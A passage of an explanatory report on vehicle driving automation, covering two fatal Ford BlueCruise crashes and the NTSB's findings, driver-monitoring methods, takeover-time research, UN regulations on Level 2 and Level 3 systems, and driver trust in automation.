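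Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m. on 3 March, another Mach-E in hands-free mode was travelling north in the left lane of Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. Roadworks had lowered the limit from 55 mph to 45, and the car was doing 72. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Mach-E hit the Elantra and killed the drivers of both stopped cars, one standing in the road and the other getting out of his car. Again, neither the Mach-E nor its driver braked or swerved.

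This car also recorded what its sensors detected in the two seconds before impact. At 2.0 and 1.8 seconds, it was tracking a moving vehicle, probably a Hyundai Genesis that had just swerved round the stopped cars. It then registered no vehicle ahead until 0.4 seconds before impact, when it detected the Elantra 15 metres away. Its confidence in that detection was 0 on a scale of 0 to 5, and automatic braking required a 5. The software requested a collision warning only in the last 0.2 seconds.

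The Elantra would have been in view for at least 524 feet (160 metres) if nothing was in the way. The table uses the San Antonio braking assumptions and a 2-second response time.

| | At 72.4 mph | At 45 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Time in view | 4.9 s | 7.9 s |
| Response time | 2.0 s | 2.0 s |
| Latest moment to brake, before impact | 1.9 s | 1.2 s |
| Time to spare | 1.1 s | 4.7 s |

The Genesis may have blocked the view long enough to use up the spare second at the higher speed. The NTSB could not tell when the Genesis changed lanes because the Ford's module kept only two seconds of data.

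The 23-year-old driver was also drunk. The NTSB used a hospital test taken three and a half hours after the crash to estimate that her blood alcohol had been 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL at the time of impact, about twice the level at which Pennsylvania presumes impairment. A separate test found THC, the main psychoactive chemical in cannabis. The system had warned her to look at the road 26 seconds before the crash. For the last five seconds, it recorded her as looking ahead and rated her as attentive with high confidence. A picture taken by the system's camera two seconds before impact shows her holding what looks like a phone.

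She later faced charges of homicide while driving under the influence. According to an Associated Press story in Newsday, the case had no trial date when the NTSB published its findings in March 2026.

### What the NTSB blamed

In both cases, the NTSB found that the probable cause was the driver's failure to respond. In San Antonio, it attributed this failure to distraction, probably by the navigation screen, that stemmed from overreliance on the automation. The inability of the car's systems to detect and respond to the Honda contributed, as did the Honda's position in the lane. In Philadelphia, it attributed the failure to alcohol impairment, possibly made worse by cannabis, and to distraction, probably by a phone, that also stemmed from overreliance. Speeding contributed, as did Ford's design, which did not link BlueCruise to the car's speed-limiting system.

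The evidence for overreliance is good in the San Antonio crash, where an experienced owner repeatedly looked away for seconds at a time. It is much weaker in the Philadelphia crash, partly because a drunk driver may use a phone even in a car with no automation. Investigators also never interviewed the driver and could not determine how well she knew the car, although their report later states that unfamiliarity played no part in either crash.

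Ford answered that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", according to a CNN story carried by KTVZ. The NTSB found no mechanical defects in either car before the crash, but it found deficiencies in Ford's design of the system. Equipment can work as designed and still fail to detect a stopped car, a kind of danger that ISO 21448 covers. Ford also pointed out that one of the drivers was impaired, as Shepardson reported for Reuters, and promised to give the recommendations "serious consideration". The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), had three investigations of BlueCruise open at the time.

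### What driver monitoring measures

A car cannot measure attention directly. It measures something that usually goes with attention, and each measure misses something.

The oldest method of monitoring the driver measures the torque their hands apply to the steering wheel. In BlueCruise's hands-required mode, the first warning appears after 15 seconds without torque. Torque shows that someone is touching the wheel, but a driver can do that while reading. The method can also leave the car without information about the driver for long periods. Before a fatal Tesla crash in Williston, Florida, in 2016, the car's Autopilot was on for 37 minutes and detected torque for a total of 25 seconds, according to the NTSB.

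A camera can track the direction of the driver's head, which is easy to measure but imprecise, because people can glance at a screen by moving only their eyes. Gaze tracking also measures where the eyes point. Ford's software sorts gaze direction into zones such as the windscreen, the instruments and the centre screen, and counts the driver as attentive only when their gaze is in the windscreen zone.

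A common measure of drowsiness is the share of time a driver's eyes are almost closed. But eyelids also drop when a person looks down, so the software has to distinguish a tired driver from one reading a low screen. In the picture taken two seconds before the San Antonio crash, one of the driver's eyes appears closed and the other half open, while the gaze record shows him looking at the screen.

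Ford's camera system did not try to detect drowsiness or impairment. A separate feature in the Mach-E checks the driver's steering for signs of drowsiness, so it does not work while BlueCruise is steering, when the driver has less to keep them awake.

A driver who seems to be watching the road may not be paying attention. Gaze tracking estimates only the direction in which a driver is looking. When investigators tested another driver in a matching Mach-E, they found that the system could classify looking at a phone as looking at the road. A driver may also face the road while thinking about something else, or be too drunk to react. Some drivers see a hazard but trust the car to deal with it.

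Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, already has stricter tests for driver monitoring, with the following requirements for its top ratings.

| | Ford system in the crashes | Euro NCAP |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Alert after 5 s | Alert after 3 s |
| Repeated short looks away | Not counted together | Detected at 10 s in total within 30 s |
| What restarts the count | A brief look at the road | A 2-second look at the road |
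| Phone use | Not detected | Detected |

The rule on repeated looks might not have produced a warning in San Antonio. The NTSB calculates that the driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, but most of the long look that set off the alert at 29 seconds happened before that period began. Only about one second of it counts, which makes the total at least 10 seconds and perhaps 13. That just reaches Euro NCAP's limit, and the count would have restarted if he had looked at the road for two seconds at any point between looks. The three-second rule would more clearly have helped, because it would have triggered the second alert at least two seconds earlier, when the car was 67 metres further back.

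### What drivers do on ordinary trips

Naturalistic studies use cameras in cars to record people on their own journeys. They can show how most people supervise, which crash investigations cannot because they begin with a failure. The NTSB reviewed several of these studies and consistently found that drivers were more likely to do other things, such as handling a phone or using the car's screen, with assisted driving on than when driving by hand. Their average and longest looks away from the road were also longer.

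These comparisons need some care because people switch on assistance where the road is easy, and they might look away more there in any car. Research by Lin and colleagues, which the NTSB also cites, found that drivers disengage in situations they consider less risky. That could be sensible if they judged the risk correctly. But in San Antonio, a straight, empty motorway at night looked safe, even though BlueCruise would not slow down for a stopped car in those conditions.

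A system's design also affects how drivers behave. In a 2025 study by Reagan and colleagues, drivers did considerably more secondary tasks with a newer system, which steered for longer without interruption, than with an earlier one from the same manufacturer. Drivers gave less supervision to the system that needed less help, which is close to what Bainbridge predicted. Another 2025 study, by Mueller and colleagues, recorded drivers using a system that required hands on the wheel. They received a first hands-off warning every 3.2 miles on average, or about every three minutes at 65 mph, so they were routinely taking their hands off the wheel.

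Some designs keep the driver involved without repeated reminders. A system that yielded more easily to the driver's steering kept the car in its lane less precisely but improved the driver's engagement (Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura, 2024). The NTSB explains that drivers can feel the imperfect tracking, which discourages them from leaving the driving to the car. This evidence from assisted driving supports the argument for haptic shared control, but the approach works only while the driver's hands are on the wheel.

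### Whether assisted driving reduces crashes

Forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking reduce crashes, and most cars with assisted driving have both. To measure the effect of assisted driving itself, researchers have to compare cars that differ only in whether they have it.

Cicchino studied this in 2024 for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US motor insurers. The study compared the crash rates of Nissan Rogues (model years 2017 to 2019) and BMWs (2013 to 2017) that could steer and control their speed against those of the same or similar models that had only crash-avoidance features. After allowing for differences such as headlight quality, it found no lower crash rate in the cars with assistance. According to the NTSB, the study concluded that these systems are more a convenience than a safety feature.

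This is the best evidence the NTSB offers, but it is not precise enough to show that assistance makes no difference. The study compared cars that had the systems, whether or not drivers were using them. Suppose drivers use assistance for a fifth of their driving, and it cuts crashes during that driving by 20%. If crashes would otherwise be evenly spread, the total falls by only 4%. A change that small, in either direction, is hard to detect. The cars were also older models, so the result does not cover hands-free driving.

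Crash counts are even less useful for comparing systems, because a manufacturer that hears about fewer crashes will appear to have a safer system. Since 2021, NHTSA has required manufacturers to report serious crashes in which an assisted-driving system was in use within the previous 30 seconds. By December 2025, Tesla had reported 2,439, about 85% of the total, and Ford had reported 35. Tesla learned of most of its crashes from data its cars sent automatically. Ford's data transmissions did not include whether the airbags had gone off. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash after a month, when the NTSB called.

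NHTSA also can't use the counts to compare crash rates, because it doesn't know how far cars have driven with each system on, and on which kinds of road. The NTSB asked for mileage reports in 2017 and classified NHTSA's response as unacceptable in 2026.

### What the NTSB wants changed

The NTSB made six new recommendations. In three, it asked NHTSA to require new cars with assisted driving to notify the manufacturer of serious crashes, record what the system was doing, and monitor drivers well enough to catch repeated short glances away from the road and attention to a phone. It also asked the US Department of Transportation to write design guidelines for these systems, including maximum speeds that match what the sensors can handle.

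The other two recommendations went to Ford. One is to improve driver monitoring along the same lines. The other is to keep automatic emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use, and to limit how far the car may exceed the speed limit. Mach-E drivers could switch automatic braking off and still use BlueCruise, although neither of these two drivers had done so. The speed-limiting system was optional and let drivers choose a speed up to 20 mph over the limit, so even with it on, the car in Philadelphia could have approached the stopped vehicles at 65 mph.

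Both recommendations to Ford concern new vehicles, so they would not change cars already on the road. The NTSB can only make recommendations, and any rules would have to come from NHTSA.

An existing NHTSA rule would reduce how much the driver has to catch. From September 2029, most new cars must be able to avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at up to 62 mph, by day or night, and must at least begin to brake automatically at up to 90 mph. At 45 mph, a car that met the standard would have had to avoid the Elantra. The rule does not specify how much a car must slow down at speeds like those in the San Antonio crash. The NTSB calculates that a car going 74 mph would hit at about 39 mph if it began braking at the same distance as it would from 62 mph. In one study of rear-end crashes, that reduction in speed lowered the chance of serious or fatal injury from about 76% to less than 1%.

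### Taking the hands off the wheel

Regulation 171 governs assisted driving in countries that apply UN regulations. In January 2026, GRVA, the UN working party on automated vehicles, endorsed a second series of amendments to it, which covers hands-off driving and manoeuvres that the system starts by itself. Before the amendments can become law, WP.29 has to adopt them and the usual six-month objection period has to pass.

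The argument for allowing hands-off driving is that hands on the wheel are a poor measure of attention. Steering-wheel torque was the only check that the Williston driver was supervising his car, and the car sensed it for about 1% of the time that Autopilot was on. A camera at least measures where the driver is looking. A manufacturer can also restrict hands-free use to roads it has mapped, as Ford does, a safeguard that the NTSB praised.

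The European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety organisation in Brussels, objected to the change. The BlueCruise crashes lend support to its objection. Both cars had gaze monitoring and were on roads that Ford had approved for hands-free driving, and the monitoring failed in two different ways within eight days. Hands-off driving also removes the shared steering that seems to keep drivers involved. But two crashes cannot show that hands-free systems are more dangerous than hands-on ones, since the earlier fatal Tesla crashes happened with systems that monitored steering torque. Requiring hands on the wheel as well as camera monitoring would be safer, but it would be less comfortable for the driver and the manufacturer would lose a selling point.

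Supervision is harder when the system starts a manoeuvre itself. A driver who asks for a lane change has normally looked in the mirror and decided that it is safe. When the system starts to overtake, the driver has to notice that the car is about to move, check the next lane and judge whether the manoeuvre should go ahead, all before the car crosses the line. The driver is then supervising tactical decisions as well as steering. If the car announces the manoeuvre a few seconds ahead, or waits for the driver to confirm it, the driver has more time for these checks. System-initiated manoeuvres also spare the driver from choosing when to change lanes, and could prevent some changes that a hurried driver would have made into too small a gap.

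### Assistance added after the sale

In September 2026, US authorities opened an investigation into an aftermarket device made by Comma. Owners install it in their cars, and its software steers and controls the speed through the car's own equipment while the driver supervises. The investigation does not mean that the device has been found defective.

Such devices divide responsibility for supervision, because one company built the brakes, the steering motor and the collision warning, and another wrote the software that the driver has to watch. A driver who knows the original system's limits has to learn a second set. After a crash, the car's own records may not show what the added software detected or commanded. The NTSB recommendations on recording and driver monitoring would not solve this problem, because they apply to new cars with factory-installed assisted driving.

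## Handing control back to the driver

A driver supervising an assisted car is supposed to watch the road, but a fallback user at Level 3 may have spent the last half hour watching a film. When the car issues a takeover request, this person has to work out what is around the car and why the system is handing back control. Meanwhile, the car travels 17 metres every second at 60 km/h, or 36 metres at 130 km/h.

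### Four ways for control to change hands

A planned handover happens at a place the system can find on its map, such as the end of the motorway. The system can issue the takeover request a minute or more ahead, so the driver has time to finish a sentence, put the phone away and look around.

An urgent takeover request follows a problem the system could not plan for, such as unmapped roadworks, heavy spray or a failing sensor. The time the driver has to take over depends on how early the system detects the problem and how long it can keep driving safely afterwards.

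The driver can also take over without being asked. In *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues tested eight professional driving assessors in real Dutch traffic jams, in a car that seemed to drive itself. The assessors received 54 non-urgent requests to take over and 34 urgent ones, four of which were escalations of a non-urgent request. They also took over 43 times without a request, about a third of all takeovers. A driver who takes over unprompted has usually noticed and understood something first, which makes this the easiest kind of takeover for the driver. The main danger is an accidental takeover, for example when a knee knocks the steering wheel.

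Handover is hardest when the system fails without detecting its mistake and so issues no takeover request. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues had 76 people supervise a very reliable car on a test track. At the end of the drive, the car failed to respond to a stationary car or a large bag in its lane. Twenty-one drivers (28%) hit the obstacle even though they were looking at it, apparently because they expected the car to act. They were watching the road, as Level 2 requires, whereas a fallback user who was reading would not have seen the obstacle.

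### From the chime to a useful action

A takeover has five stages, which partly overlap.

| Stage | What the driver does | What can delay it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Hears, feels or sees the request | Headphones, sleep, a warning that is only visual |
| Look | Turns from the film or phone to the road | An absorbing task, a screen low in the car |
| Hands and feet | Takes the wheel and finds the pedals | A laptop or cup in the hands, a reclined seat |
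| Understand | Works out the hazard, the nearby traffic and the options | Dense traffic, an unexplained request |
| Act | Brakes, steers or deliberately carries on | Uncertainty about what the car is still doing |

Takeover time is the interval from the takeover request to a specified driver action, but studies use different actions. Zhou and colleagues measured the time until the driver pressed the brake pedal. In the Dutch experiment, the assessors took control by pressing two buttons on the steering wheel. A driver can press a button before understanding the situation, so two experiments can both report a takeover time of two seconds when their drivers have reached different stages of the takeover.

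Takeover quality is how well the person drives after taking back control. Common measures are the shortest time to collision, the hardest braking, how far the car drifts in its lane and whether the driver checked the mirrors.

A driver can take over quickly and still respond badly. Suppose a car travelling at 130 km/h issues a takeover request because its lane is closed ahead. One driver grabs the wheel after three seconds and steers left into an overtaking car. Another takes five seconds, checks the mirror, lets the car pass and then changes lanes. The second driver travels 72 metres further before acting but avoids the crash. Zhou and colleagues recorded a milder case in their urgent scenario, where one driver did clearly worse when the automation kept half the control. That driver reacted 0.8 seconds sooner than in an ordinary takeover but did not brake effectively, and reported a much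 higher workload.

Drivers also take longer to return their attention to the road than their hands to the wheel. Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite on-road research by Pipkorn and colleagues (2024), who found that drivers needed at least 15 seconds before they looked at the road ahead as much as in normal manual driving. By most definitions, the takeover would have ended long before then.

### How long drivers take

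Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) reported one of the first influential experiments in *"Take over!" How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?* In a motorway simulator, 32 people did a visual task while the car drove. The car then signalled them to take over either five or seven seconds before it would reach an obstacle blocking the lane. Drivers with five seconds acted after about two seconds. Those with seven seconds acted a second or more later, using the extra time to look first. The quicker responses were generally worse, with harder braking and fewer checks of the mirrors and the next lane.

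In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton measured how long drivers took to resume control with no obstacle ahead. The 26 drivers travelled along a simulated motorway at 70 mph and took over at their own pace when the car prompted them. In some trials they were reading a magazine when the prompt came. The median time was about 4.6 seconds without the magazine and 6.1 seconds with it. Individual times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, and a car at 70 mph travels about 800 metres in the longest of these.

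*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the largest collection of results, combining 129 studies. The studies' mean takeover times averaged about 2.7 seconds but ranged from 0.7 seconds to almost 20. According to a summary by Bazilinskyy and colleagues, drivers took over faster in urgent situations, when they were not holding a device, and when the request combined a visual signal with sound or vibration. Age had no consistent effect. Soares and colleagues (2021) reviewed 36 simulator experiments and also linked urgency, the driver's other activity and the complexity of the scene to how well drivers steered and controlled their speed.

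These results are compatible, even though Eriksson and Stanton's median is about twice Zhang and colleagues' average. An experiment that gives people five seconds before a crash cannot record a successful takeover after ten. The average from such an experiment therefore shows how fast people can act when they must, while Eriksson and Stanton's experiment shows how long they take when nothing forces them to hurry. If a designer allowed only 2.7 seconds for a takeover, every driver would have to respond as quickly as in an emergency.

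In the comparison across 129 studies, the link between urgency and how quickly drivers took over may not be entirely causal, because researchers who chose urgent scenes may also have used different simulators, other tasks or more experienced volunteers. Gold and colleagues' experiment is better evidence of causation because it varied the warning time within one design.

### Why the average misleads

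A handover fails when a driver responds too slowly, and the average response time gives little information about that driver. Suppose engineers test two designs for a takeover request, and response times for both follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses.

| | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 4.5 s | 5.0 s |
| Spread (standard deviation of the logarithm) | 0.5 | 0.25 |
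| Average | 5.1 s | 5.2 s |
| Still not in control after 10 s | 5.5% | 0.3% |

Design A has the better median and average times, but 20 times as many drivers take more than ten seconds to respond. If a fleet issued 100,000 requests a day, 5,500 would go unanswered for ten seconds with design A and about 280 with design B. Zhang and colleagues found that studies with longer average times also had more variation between drivers, so a change that slightly slows the typical driver may slow the slowest drivers much more.

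Small experiments rarely include the slowest drivers. If one driver in a hundred would take dangerously long to respond, a study of 32 people has a 72% chance of including none. The volunteers may also be unusually quick. Even among Zhou and colleagues' participants, who were aged 22 to 34, reaction times in the urgent scenario ranged from 0 to 3.3 seconds. A time of zero can't be a response to the request, so at least one driver must have been braking already.

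According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission proposed guidance in April 2026 that tests of automated systems should include people with the range of skills and behaviour expected among users, instead of only engineers. The proposal also encourages manufacturers to justify mathematically the number of people they tested. In a separate revision for tests of the fallback response, however, the Commission removed references to user numbers and to statistical methods for judging sample size. This gives manufacturers flexibility, but the number of people tested matters most in handover tests.

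### What simulators and test drives leave out

Most takeover experiments use simulators because researchers can't put volunteers at risk of a real collision, and because a simulator can present everyone with the same hazard at the same moment. But drivers in a simulator can't get hurt, and they receive takeover requests far more often than they would on the road. Zhou and colleagues gave each person ten requests in about 20 minutes and told them to monitor the surroundings, so their results describe people who were already watching and had good reason to expect a request.

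In the on-road research that Bazilinskyy and colleagues reviewed, drivers responded faster on real roads than in simulators, and faster still after several rides. Real traffic may make people more alert. But on-road experiments have to avoid serious danger, so they mostly measure calm takeovers, and practice over a few rides does not show how a driver would respond to an urgent request eight months after the last one.

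A road test can still leave out much of real driving. In the Dutch experiment, each assessor sat in the back behind a wooden partition and watched the road on a television screen. The steering wheel in front of them moved but did not steer, and a hidden professional driver controlled the car, a setup known as a "Wizard of Oz" design. The assessors kept checking the mirrors and neighbouring lanes while the system was on. Bazilinskyy and colleagues conclude that safe use of Level 3 requires active monitoring, which makes Level 3 harder to distinguish from Level 2.

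That conclusion goes further than the evidence supports. The researchers told the assessors, who judge driving for a living, that their main task was to monitor the system, and asked them to say aloud what they noticed. Sessions averaged just over an hour. The assessors' comments are useful for understanding what a good takeover requires, such as knowing the free space around the car before accepting control. The comments cannot show that an ordinary owner in a daily traffic jam would keep watching, or that Level 3 is unsafe for an owner who doesn't.

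### Ten seconds in metres

Regulation 157 generally gives the driver at least ten seconds to respond before the car begins to stop by itself. The table compares how far the car travels in that time with the minimum forward detection range the regulation requires of its sensors. The last two rows assume braking at 4 m/s², the regulation's normal limit for stopping when the driver has not taken over.

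| | At 60 km/h | At 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Distance covered in 10 s | 167 m | 361 m |
| Minimum forward detection range | 46 m | 150 m |
| Time to cover the detection range | 2.8 s | 4.2 s |
| Distance to stop at 4 m/s² | 35 m | 163 m |
| Ten seconds plus stopping | 201 m | 524 m |

If a car at 130 km/h first detects a fallen load 150 metres ahead, it will reach it in 4.2 seconds. That is less than the shorter warning in Gold and colleagues' experiment, and far less than ten seconds. A takeover request would come too late, so the controller has to brake or steer by itself. If it started braking after half a second, it would need to decelerate at almost 5 m/s² to stop in time.

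Ten-second handovers therefore work for conditions the system can detect in advance from a map, a weather report or a slow decline in its own measurements, and for faults that leave it able to drive for a while. A car at 130 km/h would have to recognise an object on the road from half a kilometre away to give ten seconds' warning and still have room to stop afterwards.

Sensors with a range well beyond the minimum help only up to the distance at which the software can tell a tyre from a shadow, and a bend or a lorry can still block their view. It is safest to assume that the fallback user will be of no help with sudden hazards, so for those few seconds a Level 3 car has to drive as well as a Level 4 car would.

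### What Regulation 157 requires

United Nations (2020) lists 57 parties to Regulation 157. An amendment in force since January 2023 raised the top speed to 130 km/h and added provisions for lane changes and minimal-risk manoeuvres (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R157*, 2021). Bazilinskyy and colleagues explain that a car may use the system above 60 km/h only if it can change lanes while stopping, which gives it a chance of reaching the hard shoulder.

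The car must check throughout that the fallback user is in the seat, belted and available. It looks for signs of availability such as blinking, deliberate head or body movement, or use of the car's controls. If it has detected fewer than two kinds of sign in the last 30 seconds, it gives a warning. If the warning has no effect, the car must issue a takeover request, which the regulation calls a transition demand, within 15 seconds of the warning's start.

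The system also issues the request when it detects a fault or an unplanned event that it can't handle for long. For a planned event, such as the end of the motorway, it must issue the request early enough for the car to stop before the event even if nobody responds. In the table's example at 130 km/h, that means at least 524 metres before the event.

Once the takeover request begins, the car suspends any film or game on its own screens and keeps driving. It must strengthen the warning within four seconds. When the driver takes hold of the steering wheel, the system checks gaze or head movement to confirm that the driver is attentive before it switches off. If the driver doesn't respond, the car waits at least ten seconds after the request before slowing down with its hazard lights on, and the driver can still take over while it brakes. After a severe fault, the car may begin stopping immediately.

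If a driver falls asleep just after the system last detects that they are available, the car could drive for 30 seconds before the warning, another 15 before the request to take over and another 10 before braking. Stopping from 130 km/h would then take 9 seconds. In total, the car could travel about 2.1 kilometres over 64 seconds with nobody able to drive. To be safe at Level 3, a system has to handle this whole period without the driver, however good its warnings are.

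Regulation 157 lets the driver override the system at any time by steering, braking or accelerating, except that the car may weaken or ignore an input that would cause an imminent collision. The regulation also requires a minimum steering force, so that a light knock does not end automated driving.

The regulation covers what the car does while it waits better than it covers what the driver understands before taking control. A driver who looks at the road and grips the wheel passes the attention check, but drivers in Victor and colleagues' study hit an obstacle they were looking at. A gaze camera can't confirm that a driver has noticed a motorcycle beside the car. Requiring a mirror check would help, but drivers could learn to make the required glance without noticing much.

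### What Regulation 185 adds

Regulation 185, the broader draft that the World Forum adopted in June 2026, distinguishes automated features that rely on a fallback user from those that don't. For features that do, it covers whether that person is available and requires them to be "suitably engaged" before control passes. The draft counts steering wheel contact and gaze directed to "the driving task relevant area" towards engagement.

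Guidance in a proposal that GlobalAutoRegs summarises defines that area as the windscreen, the front side windows, the three mirrors and the instrument display. Looking at one of these zones might be enough, depending on the feature and the situation. If an assessor accepted the instrument display alone, a driver could pass after reading the takeover message without having seen the road.

On 1 and 5 October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed changes, which GlobalAutoRegs lists. The table compares them with Regulation 157.

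| | Regulation 157 | Proposed for Regulation 185 |
|---|---|---|
| Signs that the person is ready | Hands on the wheel, and gaze or head directed at driving | In a position to use the controls, looking at several relevant areas, and responding appropriately to the transfer |
| Escalation | Within four seconds | When the person is not re-engaging as expected |
| Films and games on the car's screens | Suspended at the request | Suspended at the start of the handover |
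| Nobody is ready when time runs out | The car begins to stop, normally after at least ten seconds | The car ends the handover and begins to stop |
| The driver starts a takeover but is not ready | The car may ignore inputs that would cause an imminent collision | The car may go back to driving itself |

Most of the proposals would close gaps or settle ambiguities. For example, the current text could be read as requiring a system to begin a handover whenever the user asks, even if the user is half asleep. For features that do not rely on a fallback user, the five sponsors would let a handover begin only if the system determined that the user was available to drive.

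They also propose that the car reduce its control gradually as the driver takes over, and increase it again if the car begins to respond unsafely. This partly protects the driver from a clumsy first movement. But for a few seconds the driver may not know how much of the steering they control, which is the difficulty with blended control. The proposal to tell the user promptly when a handover has ended, and why, would help only afterwards.

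Another proposal, consistent with the arithmetic above, would require the car to stop by itself instead of starting a handover if there is not enough time for one. An early notice to prepare, such as "motorway ends in two minutes", would not start the time allowed for the handover.

The draft calls the stopped state a "mitigated risk condition", a weaker term than the "minimal risk condition" used in other standards. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises an SAE International proposal to clarify that a car leaving its design domain must aim to stop in a safe place and obey traffic rules, with or without a fallback user. The car would therefore have to avoid stopping in a live lane if it could, even with a person in the seat.

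The working group expects to submit intermediate drafts of these changes by January 2028 and final drafts by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

### Handing over to assisted driving

A Level 3 jam feature limited to 60 km/h has to hand control back to the driver whenever traffic clears. Under Regulation 157, the car may not automatically switch to lane centring or adaptive cruise control then, so the driver takes over without continuous assistance and has to switch it back on. The trade associations of carmakers and suppliers raised the question of automatic activation in a paper for the UN working party's February 2021 session (listed on GlobalAutoRegs).

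Germany and the United Kingdom proposed on 3 December 2025 that the new regulation permit an automated driving system to fall back to assisted driving. The proposal is listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project*. By May 2026 the working group had put "ADS to ADAS transitions" on its list of provisions to amend or improve in future. The decision on whether to allow such transitions as a general rule therefore appears to have been postponed until after the regulation's adoption.

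There is a good argument for keeping lane centring on after a takeover. A driver's gaze may need 15 seconds or more to return to normal, and the first steering movement may be clumsy. Lane centring would keep the car in its lane while the driver looks around, so it seems wrong to switch off all assistance when the driver is least prepared.

The argument against it is that the driver may not realise that anything has changed. Researchers call this mode confusion, a mismatch between what the user thinks the system is doing and what it is doing. Van der Ploeg, Subraveti and colleagues (2025), in *Application of SOTIF for the assessment of HMIs*, trace it to three causes. Each could occur after a switch from Level 3 to Level 2:

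- The driver misperceives what the car is doing. The wheel is still turning by itself, so the driver assumes that automated driving is still on.
- The driver has wrong knowledge of the system, for example believing that both modes detect stopped vehicles equally well.
- The driver knows which mode is on but misjudges what it means for safety, and finishes a message because the car seems to be coping.

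Van der Ploeg and colleagues also distinguish knowing that a car has several modes from knowing which one is active. A manual or a lesson from the dealer can teach drivers that the modes exist, but knowing which one is active depends on the car's display, sounds and feel.

Hands-free assisted driving, which the pending amendments to Regulation 171 would allow, makes the two modes feel even more alike. The car could be steering while the driver's hands rest in their lap, both before and after the handover. The differences would be a coloured light, a message and a legal duty to watch the road. If the driver didn't notice the change and the car gave a gaze alert after five seconds, as Ford's system did, the car would travel 83 metres at 60 km/h before the alert.

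Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite an on-road study by Kim and colleagues (2025) that found this kind of confusion after a transition from Level 3. In a letter about automatic lane changes, the European Transport Safety Council warned that mixing the driver's duties at Levels 2 and 3 would lead to "confusion and contradiction".

Whether the driver is ready before the car switches to assisted driving could settle much of the dispute. If the car waits until the driver is looking at the road and ready to drive, then keeps lane centring on, the driver loses little and gains some help. If it switches because the driver has not responded, nobody is supervising a system that needs supervision, so the car should stay in automated driving until it can stop. A rule that allowed only the first kind of transition would keep most of the benefit, though the car would still have to make the new mode unmistakable.

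### Level 3 cars on sale

Honda leased 100 cars with a Level 3 traffic-jam feature in Japan in 2021. Mercedes-Benz began selling Drive Pilot in Germany in 2022, at up to 60 km/h, and raised the limit to 95 km/h in 2025 for cars following another vehicle in the right-hand lane. It also offered a version in California and Nevada for speeds up to 40 mph. BMW introduced Personal Pilot L3 in the German 7 Series in 2024, for motorway traffic at up to 60 km/h. The same car could have Level 2 hands-free assisted driving at up to 130 km/h, so a driver might use both levels on one trip.

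It is unclear which of these a private buyer can still order in October 2026, because carmakers have been withdrawing Level 3 systems as well as introducing them. Mercedes-Benz left Drive Pilot out of the revised S-Class it presented in January 2026 and focused on more capable assisted driving, though cars already sold with Drive Pilot remain on the road. The first two models approved in China were a Changan for traffic jams at up to 50 km/h in Chongqing and an Arcfox for up to 80 km/h in Beijing. Their approvals covered designated operators and stretches of road, not ordinary sale to the public.

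Approving the technology under Regulation 157 also does not determine where an owner may use it. Great Britain keeps its own list of vehicles that count as self-driving, as the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* explains.

Mercedes-Benz and BMW both say that, within the stated limits, the driver may look away, for instance to watch a film on the central screen, but must stay ready to take over. If the car has to stop because nobody responds, Mercedes's Drive Pilot also calls for help and unlocks the doors so that rescuers can get in.

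The low speeds make these promises easier to keep. A car needs about 200 metres to wait ten seconds and then stop gently from 60 km/h, compared with about 350 metres from 95 km/h. In a jam, the vehicles around it are slow too. A driver who wants to read on an open motorway at 130 km/h needs a system that can drive unaided for more than half a kilometre, and a manufacturer able to build one would have less need of a fallback user.

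## Trust and reliance

What a driver expects the car to do affects how long they look away from the road and how soon they step in. Engineers usually call this expectation trust, though the word has several other meanings.

### Trust, reliance, acceptance and self-confidence

In their 2004 review *Trust in automation*, Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that someone or something will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person could come to harm. Reliance is behaviour, such as leaving lane centring on or reading while it steers. Acceptance is the willingness to have a system and use it at all. Self-confidence is a driver's trust in their own driving.

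A driver can have any of these without the others.

| Driver | Has | Lacks |
|---|---|---|
| A man thinks lane centring works well but leaves it off because he enjoys steering | Trust | Reliance |
| A woman driving home from a night shift leaves it on although it wanders, because she doubts her own steering more | Reliance | Trust, self-confidence |
| A salesman likes having it in traffic jams but never takes his eyes off the road | Acceptance | Much trust |
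| A driving instructor rates the car highly and herself higher, so she takes over at every set of roadworks | Trust, self-confidence | Reliance at roadworks |

Trust and self-confidence also affect each other, according to *Cognitive Autonomy for Human CPS*, a poster by Oishi, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2021) on modelling people who work with automation. A driver may start to use lane centring more because they trust the car more or because they have become less confident in their own driving.

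### Calibrated trust

Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Lee and See call too much trust overtrust and too little distrust. Overtrust can lead people to misuse a system, and distrust can lead them to leave a good one switched off.

They add that trust should have good resolution, meaning that it changes with the automation's capability. Trust has poor resolution if a driver trusts a car that fails once in 1,000 trips as much as one that fails once in 100,000. Trust should also be specific to a function and a moment. A well-informed driver might trust a car's steering on a clearly marked motorway but not its detection of stopped vehicles, and trust both less in low sun.

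Drivers can base their trust on what the system has done so far (performance), how it works (process) and what its designers built it for (purpose). Knowing that BlueCruise might not slow for a stopped car at motorway speeds, for example, is process knowledge that a driver could not get from any number of smooth trips. Lee and See report that trust with only one of these bases tends to be fragile. One Tesla driver interviewed for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* stopped using the automation for about a month after the car braked from 80 mph to about 40 for no visible reason.

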